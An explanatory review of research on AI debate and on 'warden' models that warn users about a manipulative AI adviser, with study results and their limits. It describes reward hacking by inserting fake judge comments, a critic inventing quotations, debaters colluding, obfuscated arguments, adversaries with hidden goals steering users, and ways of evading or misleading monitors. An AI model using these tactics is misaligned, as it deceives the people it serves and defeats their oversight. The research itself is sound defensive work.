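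An adversary could exploit confirmation bias by giving only true reasons for a wrong answer and leaving out the fact that would show it is wrong. An overseer who checked each reason would find it correct and become more confident in the wrong answer. More time would not help if the overseer spent it checking the same reasons.

Overseers could research a question before they see the AI's answer, so that its reasoning could not guide their search. But they may be able to guess the answer in advance. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone assessing whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human goals. The evaluator knows what the model will claim, has seen it do well on other tasks, and may work for an organisation that wants the claim to be true.

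## Two AIs debating before a human judge

Someone who questions a single AI adviser has to find the flaws in its answer alone, and confirmation bias makes that harder. Debate adds a second AI that argues the opposite case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, mainly as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. It usually works like this:

1. Two AIs, often copies of the same model, each receive one of two possible answers to a question. One answer is right and the other is wrong.
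2. They argue for their answers over several rounds and can respond to each other's earlier arguments.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the debate and picks an answer.
4. If the debate is part of training, the AI whose answer the judge picks receives a reward.

One debater always argues for the wrong answer, so every debate includes an attempt to mislead the judge. But unless the debaters have learned in training what persuades the judge, that attempt is closer to a planted error than to an optimised attack.

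A debate can also narrow a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a long and complicated change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second replies that the trace relies on the wrong version of a software library. The judge can settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the code.

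The proposal rests on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of an argument while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If that is true, more capable debaters should produce more accurate verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adds the condition that the debaters' ability to refute arguments must keep up with their ability to make them.

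### What the judge could see in earlier studies

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human ratings.

The early results seem to conflict, largely because the judges had different information. Most of the studies used questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested short debates between people, with judges who had limited access to the story. The debates did not make the judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge but let the debaters quote from it. Debate worked better than consultancy when people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

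In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the story from the judge. Debates between AIs helped both human and AI judges answer correctly, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on tasks where nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

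When the judge cannot see the story, a debater can win by quoting the passage that settles the question, which gives the judge information they otherwise lacked. Fact-checkers benefited in a similar way from seeing sources. Success in this setting does not show that debate helps people evaluate an argument when they have all the evidence but find the argument too difficult, which is the harder problem for scalable oversight.

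### People judging debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on human judges. It involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that most of them knew little about, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each making three arguments of up to 100 words. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, but they probably knew far more about the topics than the judges did.

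Participants first chose between two statements and rated their confidence. One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded research but concluded the technology was not viable. Participants then read a debate over the two statements, or questioned a consultant who defended one of them, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

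Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it slightly lower, at 48.8% instead of 51.3%. The published percentages imply these numbers of people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |

The best measure of failure here is how often people switched from right to wrong, because every debate contains a case for the wrong answer. Of the people who were right at first, 10.5% ended up wrong after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy. If the two methods were equally misleading, a difference this large would occur about one time in a thousand.

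The 44% probably understates how badly consultancy fails when the consultant is wrong. Carro and colleagues do not report results separately for right and wrong consultants. But if half of the participants who were right at first met a consultant who disagreed with them, and only those participants changed their minds, then 18 of the about 20 in that group would have given up a correct answer.

Consultancy, in which people heard only one side, also raised their confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale compared with 58 to 68. Their accuracy did not improve after consultancy.

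### How much the debates helped

The 10.5% figure represents only four of 38 people. Two other groups in the study read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. In one group, 7 of the 66 people who were right at first changed to the wrong answer, and in the other, 14 of 53 did. The total across all three groups is 25 of 157, or about 16%. Of the 167 people who were wrong at first, 58 (about 35%) changed to the right answer after reading the debate.

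Some of these changes would have happened without a debate. Many participants were unsure, and unsure people sometimes change their answer when asked again. No group answered twice without seeing any arguments, so the experiment cannot show how many of the changes the debate caused.

The final accuracy was also low. With two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%, and chance alone would produce a result at least as far from 50% as the main debate group's 57.6% about one time in six. The three groups together scored 58.6%, which is very unlikely to be chance, but about four in ten people still picked the wrong answer. Debate misled few of the people who were right at first, but failed to persuade most of those who were wrong.

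Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6% on the question they answered before reading the debate. This difference could be due to chance, but a real improvement would be useful because an overseer cannot hold a debate about everything.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They took 216 people who had read debates alone and combined their answers in groups of three, making 72 groups whose members had all read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study.

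The researchers calculated these gains by regrouping existing answers, not by testing new participants. The gains are roughly what we would expect if the judges erred independently. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority is right about 62.8% of the time. This calculation ignores differences in difficulty between questions, but it suggests that reading the same debate did not push people strongly towards the same mistakes. That is encouraging, because people who share an assistive tool often make the same mistakes.

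Discussing the debate in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Panels of AI judges did worse when they discussed the question. The researchers gave some of the AIs a correct belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of three copies of the same model, an outnumbered AI gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

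Mixed panels did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on a panel of seven AIs from different developers. The researchers also gave these AIs different personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

### When debate helps AI judges

Single AI judges had mixed results too. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could probably answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could add little and could still lead them to abandon a correct answer.

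*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate helps. A stronger AI wrote a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution, and the judge saw the whole problem. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

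Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting many more of the right ones. Catching wrong solutions is where an oversight tool most needs to help. In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In the two critic-judge pairings where the critic didn't help, judges checked solutions far less often when a critic was present.

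Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish them as a rule.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The claim that lies are easy to refute assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and report in *Debate update* that the honest debater often could not. They had already found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, they stopped debaters from exploiting an ambiguous word by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater about what the word meant. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, their term for long arguments containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

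In a simplified example, two AIs debate whether a 617-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. A quick mathematical test can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them.

The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. To support this, the debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. If the debate moves on to a range chosen at random, there is a 99.9% chance that the claim about it is true, in which case the judge will see the claim survive inspection.

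The judge cannot reject every long argument, because a correct argument may also depend on every one of its many steps. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, one debater says it is probably sound, while the other says it contains a mistake somewhere but cannot point to it.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why the quick test is easier to trust. But they constructed similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and those were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

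In their recipe, the liar starts with a wrong answer and supports it with a claim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Questioning the liar would not expose the error, because the liar does not need to know where it is.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover can break that claim down further and repeat the process until a person can judge the last claim directly.

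In the final round, the prover's reward is:

*reward = d × (t − p)*

Here *p* is the estimator's probability that the claim is true, *t* is 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if not, and *d* is 1 if the prover said *p* was too low and −1 if it said *p* was too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which one is false. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so it gains nothing on average by hiding the error.

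If all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, the prover gains 0.1 every time. The estimator therefore loses reward when it doubts a sound argument. The full protocol also rewards the prover for pointing out inconsistencies between the estimator's answers in different rounds, and the rewards grow as the debate approaches the human judge.

The main assumption is that a correct answer has a *stable* argument, meaning one that does not collapse because of small doubts about its parts. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. An argument is stable to degree *ρ* if:

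*chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε*

An argument with a low *ρ* is robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a *ρ* of 4. If each study had a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would have at most a 4% chance of changing.

By contrast, a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 1,000. An estimator could give each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong and still consistently reject the whole proof. The prover would gain almost nothing by challenging such small doubts.

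When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's answer even if it is true. The guarantee against dishonest provers does not depend on stability, and rejecting a true answer is safer than accepting a false one. But this could make the method useless for many difficult questions. The prover must also know the answer to every smaller claim, which rules out arguments the AI believes for reasons it cannot break down.

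A July 2026 version of the theory fixes an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the protocol with trained language models. *When Debate Fails*, their paper, reports misaligned incentives in practice, even though the rewards matched the theory.

### Training debaters to win

Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to persuade. Such training is the hardest test for debate because it rewards whatever convinces the judge, including tricks. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made an AI judge more accurate, but later work shows that the outcome depends heavily on the debate rules.

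In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers and supplying the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of solving the problem. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to evaluate the results.

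Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that were made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on tasks without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and would not know when to stop training.

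But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, though it could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

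Even with the limit, the critic seldom conceded that a solution was right, although the researchers told it to in one version of its instructions. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and put false accusations in bold and capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the other side reply made the judge more accurate, but the reply also used bold and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues also describe another team's experiment in which training made solutions more accurate while the critic got better at fooling the judge with baseless objections.

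Whether a lying critic matters depends on how the debate is used. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same project, compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Developers discard the critic after training and keep only the model that writes solutions, so false objections are acceptable if the solutions improve. But when someone reads a debate to decide whether to approve a piece of code, a false objection that persuades them leads to a wrong decision.

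Brown-Cohen and Kenton also point out that both AIs must be trying to win. Two AIs that shared a hidden goal could fool the judge by staging a disagreement.

### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

When the debaters are untrained, evidence from human studies suggests that debate fails more gracefully than a single advocate. People abandoned at most about 16% of their initially correct answers after a debate, counting changes that would have happened anyway, compared with 44% after hearing a single advocate. Reading explanations for both sides also limited harm in the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues.

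The strongest reason for doubt is that human mistakes are systematic. If many people share a false belief or find the same kind of statistic persuasive, a debater can learn to exploit it. The honest debater may present a correct rebuttal and still lose, just as a critic in the Codenames experiment could not help an overseer who rejected correct criticisms. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

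Breaking a question into smaller ones can make this worse, because it gives a dishonest debater more chances to find a claim that people misjudge. Suppose people reliably misjudge 1% of simple claims. Checking one claim at random would reach such a claim only 1% of the time, but an argument with 100 independent claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A debater who can find that claim and steer the debate towards it will win.

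Prover–estimator debate has the same problem, because its proof assumes that the human's final judgment is correct. If the prover steers the debate to a claim that people wrongly believe, an honest estimator loses points for giving the true probability. The estimator could instead predict the human's mistake, but that answer might contradict what it said about the larger question, and the prover also earns points for contradictions.

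Panels of varied judges protect against some of these mistakes, but voting cannot correct a false belief that nearly all the judges hold. In Carro's panels of identical AIs, adding more judges with the same false belief did not help.

A correct verdict may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a debater could win honestly and still use its choice of arguments to influence what the judge believes about something else. Each round might convey only a little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

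The 16% figure therefore cannot be assumed to hold against an attacker. Carro and colleagues describe their result as evidence about average cases rather than worst cases, and their debaters never learned from the judges' decisions. The debaters in the mathematics experiments did learn from the judge, but that judge was an AI. A direct test would train the dishonest debater against human judges, then count how many new judges it could persuade to abandon an initially correct answer.

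## A second AI that warns people of manipulation

A debate gives the judge both sides of a question, but someone asking an AI for advice usually hears only one. If that AI has a hidden goal, it can also change its approach whenever the person resists, whereas a misleading one-off explanation stays the same. A second AI could help defend against this by following the conversation and warning the person about signs of manipulation. It would have to warn them before they decide, unlike a critic that reviews finished work.

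*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls this second AI a warden. After each message from the first AI, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences, with a risk rating and one suggested action. It cannot block or change messages, and it does not see the first AI's private reasoning.

### How well the warden protected people

The researchers recruited 120 people online. Each person had four conversations with an AI, each leading to a decision. In two conversations, picked at random, the AI was an adversary with a hidden goal, and in the other two it was honest. Some participants had a warden in all four, and the rest had none. The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

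The researchers gave the adversary a goal and let it choose its own arguments, so it could adapt to each person, unlike the planted errors in many other experiments. But nobody had trained it to defeat people or wardens.

Without a warden, participants made the decision the adversary wanted 65.4% of the time. With a warden, they did so 30.4% of the time. Some of them might have made the same decision anyway, because no group decided without talking to an AI, but that applies equally to both figures. The warden helped in every scenario, though not equally:

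| Scenario | What the adversary wanted | Drop in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fund with a high broker fee that was not the best choice | 45 points |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder for a simple website project | 39 points |
| Board pitch | A bold plan that would probably pay off less than a safe one | 38 points |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points (not significant) |

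Each row is based on only about 60 conversations with an adversary, so the hiring result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a large one. But the warden could plausibly do worse there, because an honest adviser on a hiring committee also raises doubts about candidates, which makes manipulation harder to tell apart from ordinary discussion.

The file-access scenario resembles the everyday work of supervising an AI agent, where a request for approval can misdescribe the action the person is approving.

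### Other tests of live warnings

Two other experiments found that warnings during a conversation help, but neither included an honest AI, so they could not measure the harm from false alarms.

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot tried to steer them at ten set points, for example by flattering them or describing one hotel much more warmly than another. A separate AI model checked every message, and a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the model detected manipulation.

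People with no protection followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, while people who saw warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. Half of the unprotected group chose a more expensive hotel with lower ratings, compared with only 13% of the group with dismissible warnings. People who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not significantly better than having no protection. Cognitive forcing, here the required reply, again did not clearly help, although each group had only 30 people.

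The warnings changed what people did but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The group with dismissible warnings was no more likely to flag one than the unprotected group. If the warnings stopped, these people would probably be as easy to steer as before.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a larger effect. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing a harmful belief. On a 100-point scale, people without warnings moved 15.3 points towards that belief, and people with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

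But the manipulative chatbot supplied these warnings itself. Before each reply, it recorded the tactic and hidden motive it would use, and the interface showed both to the user. No real manipulator would disclose them. When the researchers asked an AI to identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with two human readers was barely above chance. The two readers agreed only moderately with each other, so the task is hard for people too. The 78% therefore shows what accurate warnings could achieve if someone found a way to produce them.

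The warden's task was easier, which may be why it worked without this inside information. It only had to detect that something was wrong and suggest a response, whereas the classifier had to name the tactic.

### Which false alarms did harm

In conversations with an honest AI, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. If people without a warden were right 80% of the time, adding one would lose about 11% of their correct judgments, less than most of the losses from wrong medical advice or wrong verdicts. But the average includes conversations in which the warden stayed silent, so a false alarm probably did more damage than that.

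The clearest harm was in the hiring and investment scenarios. Wachowiak and colleagues report that the warden often mistook a normal discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment scenario, the best fund had the highest expected return, but some participants were already inclined to choose the fund with the least bad worst case. The warden encouraged this by treating the honest AI's focus on expected returns as a possible sign of manipulation.

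False alarms about file access were less harmful. They made participants less willing to let an honest coding agent read a folder it had good reason to use. But participants usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading particular files or pasting the text, so the work could continue. Many security experts would prefer that outcome, even though it counts against the warden in the 8.6 points.

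In the board pitch, participants with a warden chose the better plan more often even when the AI was honest. The better plan was also the safer one, so the warden may have just made people more cautious, which would improve their choices whenever the cautious option is correct.

This improvement also lowers the average loss. If each scenario came up equally often, the loss in the other three must have averaged more than 11 points.

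### How common manipulation has to be

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how many conversations are manipulative and how bad each kind of mistake is. For every 100 manipulative conversations, the warden prevented 35 decisions in the adversary's favour. For every 100 honest ones, it caused 8.6 wrong decisions. If a manipulated decision is *k* times as costly as a wrong decision caused by a false alarm, the warden breaks even when the share of manipulative conversations is:

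*8.6 / (8.6 + 35 × k)*

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20%. If manipulation is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 8.6 / 358.6, or about 2.4%. At a hundred times, it is about 0.25%.

If one conversation in 100 were manipulative, then over 1,000 conversations the warden would prevent three or four manipulated decisions and cause about 85 wrong ones. That makes it not worth using for choosing a hotel. It could still be worth using for deciding whether an AI agent should have access to a company's files, because a needless refusal wastes a few minutes, while a mistaken approval could be disastrous.

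These thresholds are rough because the 8.6 points come from only about 240 honest conversations. The true figure could be close to zero or twice as high. If it were twice as high, the threshold would be 33% with equally bad mistakes and 4.7% with manipulation ten times as bad.

The calculation also assumes that people would respond to warnings as they did in the experiment, where half of the conversations were manipulative. In the researchers' simulations, wardens sent a little more than twice as many high-risk warnings about adversaries as about honest AIs. At that ratio, if one conversation in 100 is manipulative, about 98% of the high-risk warnings will be false alarms. People who receive that many will probably start to ignore them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see more of them.

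The researchers' own participants also received many false alarms. When warnings were dismissible, each person saw about 13 over 28 messages, and about four of these were on messages the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. The detector's results matched the script on 92% of messages when the researchers selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment.

### Whether a weaker model can be the warden

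People may eventually need protection from AI systems that are more capable than any warden they can trust. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI model also played the user. The 14 scenarios included the four from the human experiment, along with others such as voting and approving a new AI model for release.

The main result comes from 9,408 of these conversations, each with models from a single family, such as Claude or GPT. The strongest model in each family was the adversary and the weakest was the user. Adversaries achieved their goals 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one.

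The warden's capability made little difference. Adversaries succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the simulated user, 12.8% against a mid-level warden and 10.8% against a warden as capable as the adversary. The weakest wardens provided nearly 90% of the protection that the strongest did.

One explanation is that detecting manipulation can be easier than resisting it. The warden can detect that an adviser keeps pressing after the user has given a good reason to refuse, without having to identify the best investment. It also does not take part in the conversation, so the adversary's appeals are not aimed at it.

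Some of the benefit comes from general suspicion. Telling the simulated user to watch for manipulation worked well, though several wardens did better. The warden's advice also seems to matter. In a separate comparison, adversaries succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed risk warning. Nobody has made the same comparison with people, so part of the human result could come from participants knowing that a warden was there.

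False alarms did more damage in the simulations, where honest AIs succeeded 14.8 percentage points less often with a warden. If both mistakes are equally harmful, that raises the break-even share of manipulative conversations to about 40%. If manipulation is ten times as harmful, the break-even share is about 6%.

The simulated users were a poor substitute for people because they were harder to manipulate and usually followed the warden's advice much more closely. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare wardens, not to estimate how well a warden would protect people.

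Weak monitors can also perform badly on other tasks. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), AI monitors checked whether AI agents had cheated on their assignments. One small monitor flagged 35% of the honest, successful work, and an even smaller one flagged almost nothing, honest or not. A more capable monitor flagged only one of 44 honest submissions in a different test. A weak warden may be able to detect pressure in a conversation but not to judge whether complicated work is honest.

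### Detecting a hostile teammate from its actions

Some manipulation contains no suspicious wording for a warden to find. An adviser that only gives answers can gain people's trust by being right, then give a wrong answer when it will do the most damage.

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built such an adviser and tested it on 25 teams of three students playing a 25-round trivia game. Each round, the AI suggested an answer, and the students divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted, then learned the correct answer. For the first ten rounds, the AI was helpful and 75% accurate. For the next 15, it used a model of how the students' trust would change to decide when to lie. When it lied, it agreed with the team's most accurate member if that person was wrong. Unlike Wachowiak's adversary, it used an optimised strategy, and it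 lowered the teams' scores.

The students did give the AI's answers fewer points as its mistakes added up. But they saw the correct answer after every round, something overseers often cannot do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that without such feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

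In a later study, *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (2026), Musaffar, Singh and Bullo tested whether an AI overseer could recognise the hostile adviser from records of these games. The records contained the students' chat, everyone's choices and the points they gave, but not the trivia questions. Half of the longer excerpts came from the helpful rounds and half from the hostile ones.

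Given ten rounds at a time, OpenAI's o3 correctly classified about 82% of the excerpts and GPT-4.1 about 81%, while GPT-4o did no better than guessing. The best models did about as well with five rounds. With only one round, every model labeled the adviser harmless every time. After the researchers trained one model on 50 examples, it caught all the hostile rounds but also flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones.

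At a false alarm rate of 17.8% per round, an honest adviser would have an 86% chance of at least one false alarm in ten rounds, if rounds were independent. The chance of at least three would be about 26%, so waiting for three flagged rounds would protect more honest advisers, but it would also give a hostile adviser more time to do damage. In the study, a threshold of three worked best, with about 78% accuracy.

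The paper says the overseer could not see the correct answers, but the instructions it reproduces list the correct answer among the data for each round. If the overseer had that information, its task was easier, because it could partly have been counting the adviser's mistakes, which would be impossible in many real tasks. Also, all the helpful excerpts came from early in the game and all the hostile ones from later, so other changes over time may have given the overseer clues.

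The overseer read the records after the games, and no team received its warnings. It is therefore unclear whether the students would have acted on them or done better as a result.

### An adversary that knows about the warden

In all of these experiments, the adversary tried to influence people, not the model monitoring it. Wachowiak and colleagues report no test in which the adversary knew about the warden or tried to avoid its warnings. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo acknowledge the same gap, noting that an adversary could learn to appear cooperative to the overseer.

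The warden's instructions were to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure after a refusal. An adversary that knew this could stay calm, accept objections and rely on true but selectively chosen facts. The warden would then have to judge whether the advice was good, and a weaker model might be no better at that than the user. The hiring scenario, where the warden helped least, may be the best guide to how it would do against such an adversary.

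The adversary could also try to mislead the warden, because the warden reads everything the adversary writes. A misled warden might stay silent while the user is being manipulated, or warn the user against their own correct judgment. The second failure could be worse than having no warden, because participants tended to trust the warden (3.9 out of 5 on average). They would also be unlikely to notice the problem if nobody told them which decisions had been right.

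Poonsiriwong and colleagues also note that whoever runs the monitor may have a hidden goal. They describe a monitor as a second layer of persuasion and recommend independent audits of it.

### When users rely on the warden's silence

A warden could also make people less careful. The students in Skitka's study missed events that their automated aid did not announce, and people with a warden might take the lack of a warning as a sign that the AI is honest. Smith and colleagues call a related danger a "protective honeypot", in which an interface that exposes manipulation also reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to the manipulator.

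The experiments were too short to show much of this effect. Wachowiak's participants had only four conversations each, two of them with an adversary, so they had little time to get used to a warden that was usually right. The published results also do not separate manipulative conversations in which the warden gave a warning from any in which it did not.

People who are reassured by a warden's silence could do much worse than people with no warden. Without a warden, participants avoided the adversary's choice 34.6% of the time. Suppose an adversary learned to prevent every warning, and people reassured by the silence avoided the adversary's choice only 20% of the time. The warden would have reduced their correct judgments by 42% without telling them anything false. Researchers could measure this effect by switching the warden off without telling participants, then comparing their decisions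 with those of people who never had one.
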